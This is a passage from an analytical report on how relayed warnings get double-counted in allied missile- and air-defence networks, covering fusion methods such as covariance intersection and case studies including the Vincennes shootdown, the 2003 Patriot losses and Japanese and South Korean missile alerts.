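A fourth nation that did the same would raise the odds to 100 to 1. The loop can also repeat. If A tells its allies that its evidence now amounts to a likelihood ratio of a million, and B and C adopt that figure and send it back, A's odds reach a trillion to one. In a crisis, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a single pass raises the estimated chance of attack from 9%, with the report counted once, to 99.9%, with it counted three times.

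Double counting also exaggerates evidence that there is no attack. When a radar that detects 95% of attacks shows nothing, counting that report three times would cut the odds of an attack 8,000-fold instead of twentyfold, and staff might dismiss a real attack that the radar had missed.

Double counting did not amplify the documented false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but it could have done so in November 1979, because the false attack also reached command centres in Canada and the United Kingdom. If an officer in either country had told an American post that the attack was on allied screens too, the Americans could have mistaken their own error for an ally's warning.

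### Why the repetition is hard to see

If B forwarded A's raw radar measurement, A's software could match the time and direction of the echo with its own records and discard it. If B sends only a conclusion, A has nothing to match, because the message "B assesses a probable launch" reads the same whether B's radar detected a missile or B's duty officer read A's report. The relayed version may look new because it carries a later time, and because B's software may have moved the predicted impact point by a few kilometres and B's staff may have written "probable" where A wrote "possible".

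Britain, for example, hosts the Fylingdales radar, which is part of the US warning system, and also receives the system's combined warning. If British officers told Washington that they agreed with the warning, their agreement would be based partly on data from their own radar and partly on data from American satellites. Washington would already have counted both.

Engineers call this problem "data incest" or "rumour propagation". *Distributed multi-object tracking over sensor networks* (2015) attributes it to loops in the network. In *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, Ajgl and Straka (2024) say that nobody has properly defined "data incest" or "common information". They think the intuition is clear for fixed quantities with independent measurement errors but fails for changing ones, such as a missile's position. Two centres tracking the same missile may use the same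 assumptions about how it can manoeuvre, so their errors can be related even if they have never exchanged a message. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) also lists overlapping observations and shared starting estimates as causes.

In principle, a network could track how each centre's errors correlate with every other's. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, point out that this requires either one central computer or reliable links between all the centres. Allies with separate national systems have neither, and their links are most likely to fail in a crisis.

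### Subtracting what two estimates share

Fusion software also combines estimates of position, and double counting makes these look more accurate than they are. Suppose two centres estimate how far north a missile will land. Each estimate has a variance, its average squared error. If the errors are independent, the variance P of the combined estimate depends on the two separate variances, Pa and Pb:

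1/P = 1/Pa + 1/Pb

Suppose both estimates have a variance of 4 square kilometres, a typical error of 2 km. The formula gives a combined variance of 2. But if both estimates came from one radar, the second is a copy and the true variance is still 4. If officers used the smaller figure to draw a warning area meant to contain the impact point 95% of the time, it would contain it only about 84% of the time.

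If the centres know what they have in common, they can subtract it. With Pc as the variance of the shared estimate, the formula becomes

1/P = 1/Pa + 1/Pb − 1/Pc

For two copies from one radar, this is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4, so the variance stays at 4. Subtraction also preserves new evidence. If each centre has combined the shared radar estimate with its own independent measurement, also of variance 4, each centre's variance is 2. Naive fusion of the two centres' estimates then gives a variance of 1, while subtraction gives 1.33, the correct value for three independent measurements.

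For alarms, the equivalent is to divide by the likelihood ratio that both reports include. If evidence from B's own radar multiplies the shared likelihood ratio of 100 by 5, B reports a ratio of 500. A then multiplies its own 100 by 500 and divides by the shared 100, which gives 500.

Centres cannot always tell which evidence to subtract. Two centres, A and B, joined by a single link can record everything sent over it. Once a third centre, C, is linked to both, A's report can also reach B through C, and the record of the link between A and B will not show it. Subtraction is reliable if there is only one path between any two centres, but then one broken relay can split the network, as happened before the bomber alert of 1961. Warning networks therefore need separate routes, which make shared evidence harder to track.

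### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method in 1997 for centres that do not know what their estimates share. Their rule, covariance intersection, is

1/P = w/Pa + (1 − w)/Pb

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually picks the value that minimises the combined variance. Because the two weights add up to 1, the rule never counts the same evidence more than once. If both estimates have variance 4, the combined variance is 4 for any w.

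| Origin of the two estimates | Correct variance | Naive fusion | Subtraction | Covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copied from one radar, variance 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| One shared radar estimate plus one independent measurement each | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Two independent radars, variance 4 each | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the last row, the sources are independent, but covariance intersection discards the second radar's contribution and gives twice the correct variance.

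Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that, among rules of its general type, covariance intersection gives the tightest safe bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. The result does not necessarily hold for three or more estimates. Trumpf and colleagues extended the proof to two partial estimates, such as those from satellites that measure a missile's direction but not its distance.

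The rule does improve on both estimates when two sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose one radar's estimate has a variance of 1 from north to south and 9 from east to west, and another's has the reverse. Covariance intersection with w at one half gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, which makes the area of uncertainty 40% smaller than either radar's own. Treating the radars as independent would give a variance of 0.9. This gain is a good reason to use the rule to combine tracks from sensors in different places.

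The equivalent method for alarms, Chernoff fusion, offers less benefit. It raises one likelihood ratio to the power w and the other to the power 1 − w, then multiplies them. Two copies of A's alarm correctly give 100, but two independent sensors, each with a likelihood ratio of 950, also give only 950. With the earlier prior odds of 1 in a million, the chance of an attack after both alarms would come out at about 0.1%, when it should be 47%. A leader deciding whether to launch can accept this underestimate more easily than people who need to reach shelter, because it may make their warning come too late.

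Inverse covariance intersection is a compromise for centres that know something about what they share. It assumes that two estimates contain some common information of unknown size, and removes the largest amount they could have in common. For the pair of radars with opposite strengths, its stated variance would be about 1.1 in both directions. Ajgl and Straka warn that the method loses its guarantee if centres reuse estimates or replace the exact variances with cautious upper limits, and centres in an alliance are likely to do both. Ajgl and Straka also tried the opposite assumption, that both estimates contain some common noise, and found that the best combined bound was no better than covariance intersection's.

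Even covariance intersection is safe only if the variances it receives do not understate the actual error. If A's radar is ten times less accurate than its reported variance implies, the combined estimate will also be overconfident. The rule also does not check whether the object exists, so combining two copies of a ghost track still produces a ghost track, although the extra copy does not make its position look more certain.

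### What recent tests found

*A Knowledge-Centric Communication For Autonomous Cislunar Networks* (2026) combined observations from four ground stations while increasing the error that the stations shared. With no shared error, naive fusion had a typical error of 0.836, compared with 1.004 for the best station, at Dwingeloo in the Netherlands. At the highest level of shared error, naive fusion's error rose to 1.061, worse than Dwingeloo alone. The method's reported uncertainty did not change, so users would have had no sign of the decline. Covariance intersection, another fusion method, relied on Dwingeloo alone, which avoided this loss but gave up the gain available when the errors were independent.

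Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested counting rules directly in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. They simulated a hidden yes-or-no state and two sources that each gave three reports. Every report had a 65% chance of being correct. They varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source, from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies). Because they had built the simulation, they could calculate the exact probability that the state was "yes" and compare each rule's estimate with it. In the table, the error is the average squared distance from that probability.

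| Correlation within a source | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | 3 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Error from counting every report in full | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Error from counting only each source's first report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Error from giving each source one vote, by majority | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |

In the simulation, using only the first report from each source was worse than counting every report when the correlation was 0 or 0.3, although the usual advice is to count each source once. Giving each source one vote, decided by the majority of its reports, did better because it used all of them. If the same pattern held for warning data, a fusion centre would do well to combine everything that depends on one radar into a single verdict before comparing it with other sensors. However, warning sensors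 are far more reliable than the simulated 65%, and the simulation grouped the reports by source correctly, which is difficult when conclusions are relayed.

The simulation mainly tested language models, which some software now uses to combine written reports. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact answers without special instructions. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, treated three copies of a report as worth about 2.9 independent reports. Telling the models to count each source once improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies, but made all three models less accurate when the reports were independent. The prompts stated how strongly the reports depended on one another, which an officer reading an ally's message would seldom know. The test therefore shows that strong models can do the arithmetic, but not that they can detect a hidden shared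 source.

### Duplicate-message elimination

The US warning system deliberately sends some messages twice. According to the instruction that Hayes analysed, data about an event travel in parallel over a fast line that might not survive an attack and a slower line that should. If each line independently delivered 95% of messages, at least one copy would arrive 99.75% of the time. Once the fast copy has reached the correlation centre, software deletes the slow copy before anyone processes it, which Strategic Command calls duplicate-message elimination.

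This kind of filter detects copies of the same message by matching features such as the sender, the message number and the time of the event. If B's staff read A's alarm and write their own assessment, they create a new message with a new sender, number and time, so the filter does not delete it.

Engineers could loosen the filter so that it deleted any report of a launch from about the same place at about the same time. It would then remove B's reworded version, but it would also remove a real detection of the missile by B's own radar. A repeat of A's alarm and an independent confirmation can have nearly identical contents and differ only in where the evidence came from.

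The American system has other protections against repeats. The two fixed control sites for the infrared satellites often run in parallel during planned handovers, and both can release data, but only one may be the prime site at any time. If a ground unit reports one missile under two track numbers, its staff must cancel one message immediately and tell users by voice which report is valid. Both rules apply only to repeats inside the American system, so they do not cover an ally's paraphrase of a report.

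Voice reports can also cause confusion. After the first spoken report of a regional launch, the Missile Warning Center gives a summary to confirm it. An allied officer could receive the same satellite detection as a data message, a spoken report and a "confirmation", and count it as three pieces of evidence.

### One unit reports each track

Tactical data links such as Link 16 stop many duplicate reports from being sent. Several radars may track the same aircraft, but only one unit, normally the one with the best data, reports it to the network. Track-matching software and rules on reporting responsibility together determine which unit reports, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for planning these networks, *CJCSM 3115.03 Vol III* (2014).

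The rule that only one ship reports each aircraft stops five ships from reporting one aircraft as five, but it also discards evidence. If two ships each have an independent estimate of variance 4, the network receives only one estimate, losing as much accuracy as it would with covariance intersection. Officers elsewhere cannot tell from the single track whether one radar detected the aircraft or five did. If the reporting ship's radar is wrong, they may mistake the other ships' silence for agreement.

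The rule also depends on software recognising when two radars are tracking the same object, and the software sometimes gets this wrong. The rule applies only within the data link, so it does not cover the new report created when a liaison officer telephones a national headquarters about the track.

A newer design avoids losing the evidence by sending measurements to the unit that owns the track. Niziolek, Draves and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations*, simulated 108 satellites following several dozen targets for half an hour. Each track belonged to one satellite, which received relevant measurements from the others. If two satellites had started separate tracks of the same target, the software compared the tracks and rebuilt a single one from the original measurements, to avoid counting any measurement twice.

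When the satellites did the fusion themselves and a central computer scheduled their observations, they followed 34.7% of the targets to within 5 km, compared with 36.4% when a ground station did all the fusion. Decentralised fusion reduced coverage only slightly, but it created more duplicate tracks and took longer to remove them. Some satellites had only part of the information, and the software deliberately sent some measurements to several satellites. When the satellites also scheduled their own observations, they followed only 19.2% of the targets, mainly because fewer targets were in view of two satellites at a time.

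*Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (2026) reports another simulation, in which a network that shared tracks from individual sensors built exactly the same picture as a central computer. Both results favour sharing sensor-level data, although governments have reasons to withhold it.

### Provenance tags

Among these remedies, only a provenance tag can expose a reworded report as a repeat. A's alarm would carry an identifying number, and anyone who used the alarm, even in part, would have to copy the number into their own message. The number need not reveal anything about the radar, so A would lose little secrecy. The call sign in a spoken American launch report can't serve this purpose, because it identifies the speaker and not the satellite behind the report.

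| What reaches A after its own radar raises an alarm | Duplicate-message elimination | One unit reports each track | Provenance tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's message again, over a slower line | Deletes it | No effect | Shows a repeat |
| B's summary of A's alarm in new words | Lets it through | No effect, since a summary is not a track | Shows a repeat, if B copied the number |
| B's own radar track of the same object | Lets it through, correctly | Keeps B silent if A has the better track | Shows new evidence |
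| B's assessment based on both radars | Lets it through | No effect | Shows that some of the evidence is new, but not how much |

In the last case, A also needs to know how much B's own radar contributed so that it can subtract the rest. If B sent only its final verdict, A could safely treat the message as a repeat, but it would lose whatever B's radar had added.

Tags also fail if people leave them out or ignore them. An officer who reports by telephone may not read out the number. Language models can overlook even a plain statement that reports share an origin. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on news reports about invented people. Two locally run models accepted far more false claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, and ignored a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account. *Recognizing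 Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a similar problem in medicine, where a model may recognise that two papers describe one clinical trial and still give the trial too much weight. A fusion centre would therefore do better to have its software group reports by their tags before an officer or a model weighs them.

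## Wrong tracks and identities in shared air and missile defence

A provenance tag can show where a report came from, but the report may still describe the wrong object. Such mistakes have killed people in regional air defence, where crews share tracks over data links and label each one as friendly, hostile, civilian or a missile. Crews may then have only a minute or two to decide whether to fire.

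### Track 4474 and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Its missiles hit the airliner seven minutes and eight seconds after its radar first detected the plane. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them, but the ship's recordings show that the aircraft climbed the whole way.

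Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Its timeline shows that the airliner's track number changed early in the flight and that another aircraft then received the old number. The ships were exchanging tracks over Link 11, an older radio data link.

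| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | The Vincennes detects the airliner and reports it as track 4474 |
| 06:48 | The frigate USS Sides reports the same aircraft as track 4131. The Vincennes's computer recognises the match, keeps 4131 and drops 4474 |
| 06:51 | The British destroyer HMS Manchester joins the link and reports a friendly strike aircraft, more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman, as track 4474 |
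| 06:52 | An operator on the Vincennes calls up track 4474 for five seconds. It is 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots |
| 06:54 | The Vincennes fires two missiles at track 4131, which is 10 nautical miles away, climbing past 12,950 feet at 385 knots |

The ship's captain, Will Rogers, later argued that this reuse helped cause the shootdown. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, sets out his account. Each ship had its own block of numbers, but the Sides used one from outside its block. In the Gulf of Oman, an American destroyer had separately given the number 4474 to an A-6 attack jet, and the Manchester brought that number when it joined the link.

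As the airliner came within 20 nautical miles, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. Someone typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the radar screen, and the console displayed the A-6, which was descending at about 450 knots. The crew had received no alert that the computer had changed the airliner's number. On this account, every ship sent accurate data and the computer displayed the correct data for 4474, but that number no longer referred to the airliner.

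Fogarty instead blamed the false dive on stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which crew members who already believed the aircraft was an F-14 unconsciously made the data fit. He also suggested that a petty officer had read out the falling distance to the aircraft and that others had mistaken it for altitude. His report concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred on the link, because no two aircraft had held track number 4131. That finding does not rule out Rogers's account, in which the reused number was 4474.

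Two crew members recalled a target at 445 to 450 knots, which supports Rogers because it is close to the A-6's speed and the tapes never show the airliner above 385 knots. But they also recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty matched to the airliner as it fell after the missiles struck. The petty officer who reported the dive most insistently also remembered the change to 4131, so the old track number is less likely to explain his reports. Investigators could not recover what the captain and his senior officers had called up on their consoles.

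Dotterway sided with Rogers after a statistical analysis. The correlation between recorded altitude and distance was weak (−0.29) with the 4474 reading included and almost perfect (−0.997) without it. This confirms that the tapes contain two aircraft, which the timeline already shows, but not that anyone mistook one for the other. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the Navy's history office, nevertheless treats the mix-up as fact. The reused number probably explains some, but not all, of the reports of a dive.

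Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that three other crew members had supported the petty officer's report of a descent, though they may not have reached that view independently. If they were repeating him, or if all four were relying on one reading of track 4474, the captain was hearing the same evidence several times.

### How the F-14 label spread

The F-14 identity came from a separate error involving identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ship sends a radio query and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. An operator on the Vincennes selected the airliner as it took off but left his receiver set to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, and atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals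 unusually far. The operator announced an F-14, but Fogarty concluded that the reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground.

The ship's main computer, which matched each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner, only the Mode III code 6760. But the operator's spoken label spread before anyone checked it. Another crew member added "F-14" to the large display, and others reported an F-14 by radio to the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal and to the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less. Less told the ship to warn the aircraft before firing and otherwise agreed to the captain's plan, but he had no live data link and could not check the label, so his agreement added no evidence about the aircraft's identity.

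The Sides could check with its own radar. Its captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft to be an airliner because it was climbing steadily, had no radar emissions like an F-14's and did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. According to Cox, he did not report this because he assumed the Vincennes, with the most advanced radar in the fleet, had a better picture. Two of his crew remembered identifying the aircraft as an Iranian pilgrimage flight and telling a senior officer, who did not recall it. On the Vincennes, one officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning.

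Officials disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crowe's argument is persuasive about the label alone, since regional orders required ships to treat every track from Iran as a possible enemy. It is weaker when the reported dive is included, because the two errors together made an unknown aircraft seem to be attacking.

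The errors also reached the public. The task force first reported a confirmed kill of an F-14, and Crowe told reporters that the airliner had been diving outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted this with Fogarty's finding that the airliner was climbing inside the corridor.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed these losses, but its full study is classified. The Patriot system had misidentified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot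 battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it. Fox News reported that the battery had been tracking the aircraft by mistake.

The Patriots' task was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft. With a missile about to hit the battery, the crew had almost no time to question the software. The panel found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the system, an approach that would have suited a heavy missile attack.

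Almost everything in the sky was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had recognised every missile and mislabelled only one sortie in a thousand as a missile, it would have raised nine correct alarms and 41 false ones, so only 18% of its alarms would have been correct.

IFF should have exposed such mistakes, but the panel found that Mode IV, the encrypted military version, had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. New Lines Magazine reports that inquiries found the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly. Missiles don't reply to IFF either, so the battery could not use the lack of a reply to tell the aircraft from a missile. If one friendly sortie in 20 had failed to reply, there would have been about 2,050 such sorties, compared with nine missiles.

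Other radars could have provided a check, but the links between air-defence systems were too poor. The panel wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone", and that even its connection to its battalion headquarters was sometimes weak. A surveillance aircraft might have tracked the Tornado on its way home, but this would have helped the battery only if the data had reached it and someone had matched the surveillance track to the Patriot's own.

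A widely reported explanation for the loss of the Navy jet is that Patriot radars placed close together interfered with one another and created false missile tracks. The panel's public summary does not mention interference and says the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. If interference was the cause, neighbouring batteries would have been a poor check on one another, because it could have affected them all.

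The panel recommended repairing Mode IV, giving operators more control and improving the links between systems. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would give crews a reason to doubt a missile label that didn't depend on a transponder. Better links would help only if they carried tracks from different kinds of radar, because sharing Patriot's own classifications could spread one battery's mistake to every screen.

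### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Early on 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait's defence ministry reported the losses first (Jennings, *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire', crews eject*, 2026). US Central Command then announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot the aircraft down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones (CENTCOM, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

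Many observers assumed a ground battery was responsible. The next day the Wall Street Journal reported, citing three people familiar with initial reports, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes a similar report in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Central Command's statement is consistent with this account, because "air defences" can include fighters.

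Rogoway (2026, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three...*) found the report plausible but could not confirm it. Video showed one F-15E on fire and spinning to the ground without its vertical tails, which suggested a small air-to-air missile rather than a heavy ground-launched one. All six crew members survived, which also fits a small missile. A heat-seeking missile would have given the American pilots little warning, because it needs no radar beam to guide it.

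Later sources establish only that this was friendly fire. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. Central Command has published no findings from its investigation, so the role of shared data is unknown.

There are several possible causes, each needing a different fix. Someone may have given the F-15Es a hostile label that reached the Kuwaiti pilot over a data link. The pilot may have lacked a current picture of American flights because a link had failed or never existed. Or the link may have worked, and the pilot may have misjudged what was on the radar or in view. If one pilot did fire all three missiles, the losses probably came from one misidentification of the whole formation rather than three separate errors. There is no public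 evidence that AI was involved, though New Lines Magazine used the incident to warn about the dangers of AI systems while conceding that the cause might not emerge soon.

American forces have made similar mistakes with no ally involved. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The Navy's inquiry, published a year later, blamed too little joint training, weak internal checks and poor cohesion among the units (Abraham, 2026, in *Iran war*). On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command called, in a preliminary finding, "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). These cases are a reason not to assume that poor links between allies caused the losses over Kuwait.

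### Japan's corrected alerts

Errors in missile tracks also reach civilians. On 3 November 2022 Japan's public warning system, J-Alert, told people in Miyagi, Yamagata and Niigata prefectures to take shelter from a North Korean missile. The government then announced that the missile had flown over Japan into the Pacific. Later that morning the defence minister, Yasukazu Hamada, corrected this, saying the missile had disappeared over the Sea of Japan. Its early track had pointed over Japan, and the government had apparently announced the predicted crossing as an observed one. South Korea's military judged that it was an intercontinental missile that had failed after its second stage separated.

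On 13 April 2023, J-Alert warned all of Hokkaido, home to about five million people, that a missile might land on or near the island at around 8 a.m. The government withdrew the warning about 20 minutes later. Officials explained that the computer had predicted the impact from data gathered just after detection and that radar had then lost the missile. Defence Minister Hamada defended the decision to issue the warning based on the information available.

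Early tracks are unreliable because small errors grow over a long flight. If a missile has 40 minutes left to fly, an error of 100 metres per second in its horizontal speed moves the predicted impact point by 240 km. The prediction also assumes that the missile keeps working. Japan chose to warn people before a better track was available, as do the American commanders who use "assured warning", though the Japanese public may not know this.

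An ally's error is not known to have caused either alert. South Korean data on the ascent might have helped, but Japan, South Korea and the United States did not agree to share such data in real time until ten days after the November alert, and had not started by April. Even with perfect data on the ascent, no one could have predicted that a later stage would fail.

### Seoul's evacuation message

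On 31 May 2023 North Korea launched a satellite rocket southwards over the Yellow Sea. South Korea's interior ministry issued an alert for Baengnyeong, an island near the North Korean coast about 200 km from Seoul. It also sent local governments a message telling areas that had not received the alert to issue their own. The ministry meant places on and around the island, but officials in Seoul thought the instruction applied to their city too.

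At 6:41 a.m. the city sent residents a text telling them to prepare to evacuate and to let children and the elderly go first. It did not explain the danger or say where to go. At 7:03 the ministry sent its own text saying that the city had issued the alert in error. Mayor Oh Se-hoon apologised for the confusion. He said officials might have overreacted but had not made a mistake.

The sensors had correctly detected a rocket, and North Korea had announced a launch window beforehand. The error arose in the wording of a message from one office to another. A map or a list of districts would probably have prevented it, because city staff could have seen whether Seoul was included. They received an instruction without the assessment behind it, so they could not tell that a rocket over the Yellow Sea posed little threat to the capital.

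### Different figures for one missile

Japan and South Korea have often published different figures for the same launch. On 2 October 2019, Japan first announced two missiles, while South Korea reported one. Japan later concluded that a single missile had split into two parts. A radar detects a missile and a discarded stage as separate objects, so someone must decide whether they came from one launch or two.

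The differences continued after real-time sharing began. On 14 January 2024, less than four weeks after the three governments announced the new mechanism, South Korea reported that a missile had flown about 1,000 km. Japan reported a flight of at least 500 km and an altitude of at least 50 km. The two statements are compatible, because Japan gave only a minimum. The Earth's curve hides low objects from distant radars, so Japanese radars may have missed the low parts of the flight. A radar at sea level can detect an object at an altitude of 50 km from about 800 km away, but an object at 10 km from only about 360 km away.

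Published figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the shared data agreed, because each government rounds its numbers, chooses what to reveal and publishes on its own schedule. A difference can be useful to outsiders, since it suggests that the two militaries made separate estimates. If both began publishing identical numbers within minutes, they might only have copied the same track.

### Failures of sharing and failures to share

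People often cite these incidents to argue both for closer links and for more caution about them. One way to separate the two arguments is to ask whether the error would have happened without the link, and whether information someone already had would have exposed it.

| Case | What sharing did | What did not reach the people deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Brought a reused track number onto the ship and spread the F-14 label to other commands | The Sides's judgement that the aircraft was civilian |
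| Patriot, 2003 | No established role in the errors | Reliable IFF replies and tracks from other radars |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Japan, 2022 and 2023 | No known role | Possibly South Korean data on the missile's ascent |
| Seoul, 2023 | Passed on an ambiguous instruction | The area under threat |

The Vincennes case supports both arguments because it involved several errors. The link made the confusion over track 4474 possible, since without the Manchester's report a query for that number would have found no aircraft. The F-14 label originated aboard the Vincennes and would have existed without any link. The crew of the Sides had the evidence to challenge it, and a spoken message from Carlson would have been enough to do so.

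The Patriot losses are the clearest case for more sharing, although the classified evidence could change that judgement. The rule that only one unit reports each track would not have helped by itself. If a Patriot battery had been responsible for the Tornado's track, other units could have received the battery's missile label without seeing that it conflicted with their own radar data. Networks therefore need to let units that are not reporting a track challenge its identity.

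Reused track numbers need a different fix. The Manchester could not have followed a rule against reusing recently dropped numbers, because it brought 4474 from a separate group of ships, which could not have known that the Vincennes had just dropped that number. This would have been true even of a ten-minute rule, which was long enough to cover the critical period, since the number returned after about three minutes. A safer design would attach the originating unit's identifier to every track number and alert anyone following a track when its number changed. With both features, an operator who asked for the Vincennes's 4474 would have been directed to track 4131, which was still climbing.

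## Alerts that other nations read as signs of attack

A false alarm can spread even between enemies who share no tracking data, because each side's sensors watch the other's forces. Suppose a faulty computer in nation A shows an attack by nation B. A's bomber crews start their engines, command aircraft take off and military radio traffic increases. B's satellites, radars and listening posts detect this activity, and B's commanders raise their own readiness in case A is about to strike. A's intelligence staff then report that B is preparing for war, which seems to confirm the original warning.

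Dual phenomenology does not help at this stage, because B's forces are moving and every kind of sensor would correctly detect them. A's officers will overestimate the chance of attack if they forget that their own alert may have caused the movement. In the earlier example, the chance of attack after one alarm was 1 in 1,050. Suppose B would visibly raise its readiness 90% of the time if it were attacking, and 60% of the time if it were only reacting to A. B's alert then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the chance of attack to about 1 in 700. But if A's analysts compare B's alert with a quiet day, when B would make such a move in only one hour in 1,000, they get a likelihood ratio of 900 and a 46% chance of attack.

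### How far a chain of alerts would run

A simple model uses one number, r, the average number of further alerts that each alert sets off. The first alert leads to r more, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The last column of the table assumes that each alert sets off at most one other.

| r | Expected total of alerts | Chance of at least three further alerts |
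|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 73% |
| 1 | No limit | 100% |

The total grows fastest as r approaches 1. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it from 5 to 10.

Two rivals may react differently to each other's alerts. If B reacts to A's alerts with probability a, and A reacts to B's with probability b, the expected total number of alerts after a first alert by A is (1 + a)/(1 − ab). With a at 0.9 and b at 0.1, the total is only about 2.1, so one cautious side can keep the chain short even if the other reacts to almost every alert. Adding nations lengthens the chain. If each nation has a 30% chance of reacting to any other's alert, then with two nations each alert triggers an average of 0.3 more (r = 0.3), and the expected total is 1.4. With four nations, r is 0.9 and the expected total is 10. With five, the expected total has no limit.

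In the model, all alerts are equal and r is constant. Real forces have only a few levels of readiness, so a chain of alerts would reach the highest level within a few steps, and the danger would then depend on what commanders did at that level. r would also fall once the first side found its error, but it could rise as each alert made the next more believable.

### What makes a reaction more likely

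In a crisis, one side's alert can weaken the other side's safeguards. Barrett and colleagues cite an account of Russian procedures in which high alert would probably switch the warning system to a combat mode. Satellite confirmation might then matter less, and the system could send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, though with stricter criteria for identifying targets. In the United States, NORAD could likewise rely on one kind of sensor in a crisis. An alert early in the chain of events could therefore make a second false alarm harder to reject.

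Short flight times leave commanders little chance to ask what a rival's alert means. For land-based missiles, the estimates that Barrett and colleagues used most often gave Russian leaders 16 minutes to decide under launch on warning and 11 under launch under attack. For submarine missiles, the most likely figure was zero minutes under either policy. Leaders with little or no time have a strong reason to raise readiness before they know whether an attack is coming. A launch-on-warning option, such as the one in Russia's 2020 doctrine, adds pressure on the other side, whose own false alarm might then prompt a real launch.

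The rule that a lost sensor counts as a sign of attack also raises r. NORAD was prepared to apply it in a crisis, and Russian doctrine similarly allowed leaders to consider a nuclear strike after an attack on key parts of the warning system. Accidents can resemble such attacks. According to Phillips, when infrared warning satellites were new, Americans mistook a fire at a broken gas pipeline for a laser jamming a satellite's sensor. If they had responded with an alert, Soviet observers would not have known the cause.

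### Brezhnev's message

The United States launched fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft in response to the false alarm of 9 November 1979. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter a secret message through his ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He called the false alert "fraught with a tremendous danger" and said "there should be no errors in such matters". Press reports that top American leaders had not been told of the warning at the time especially worried him.

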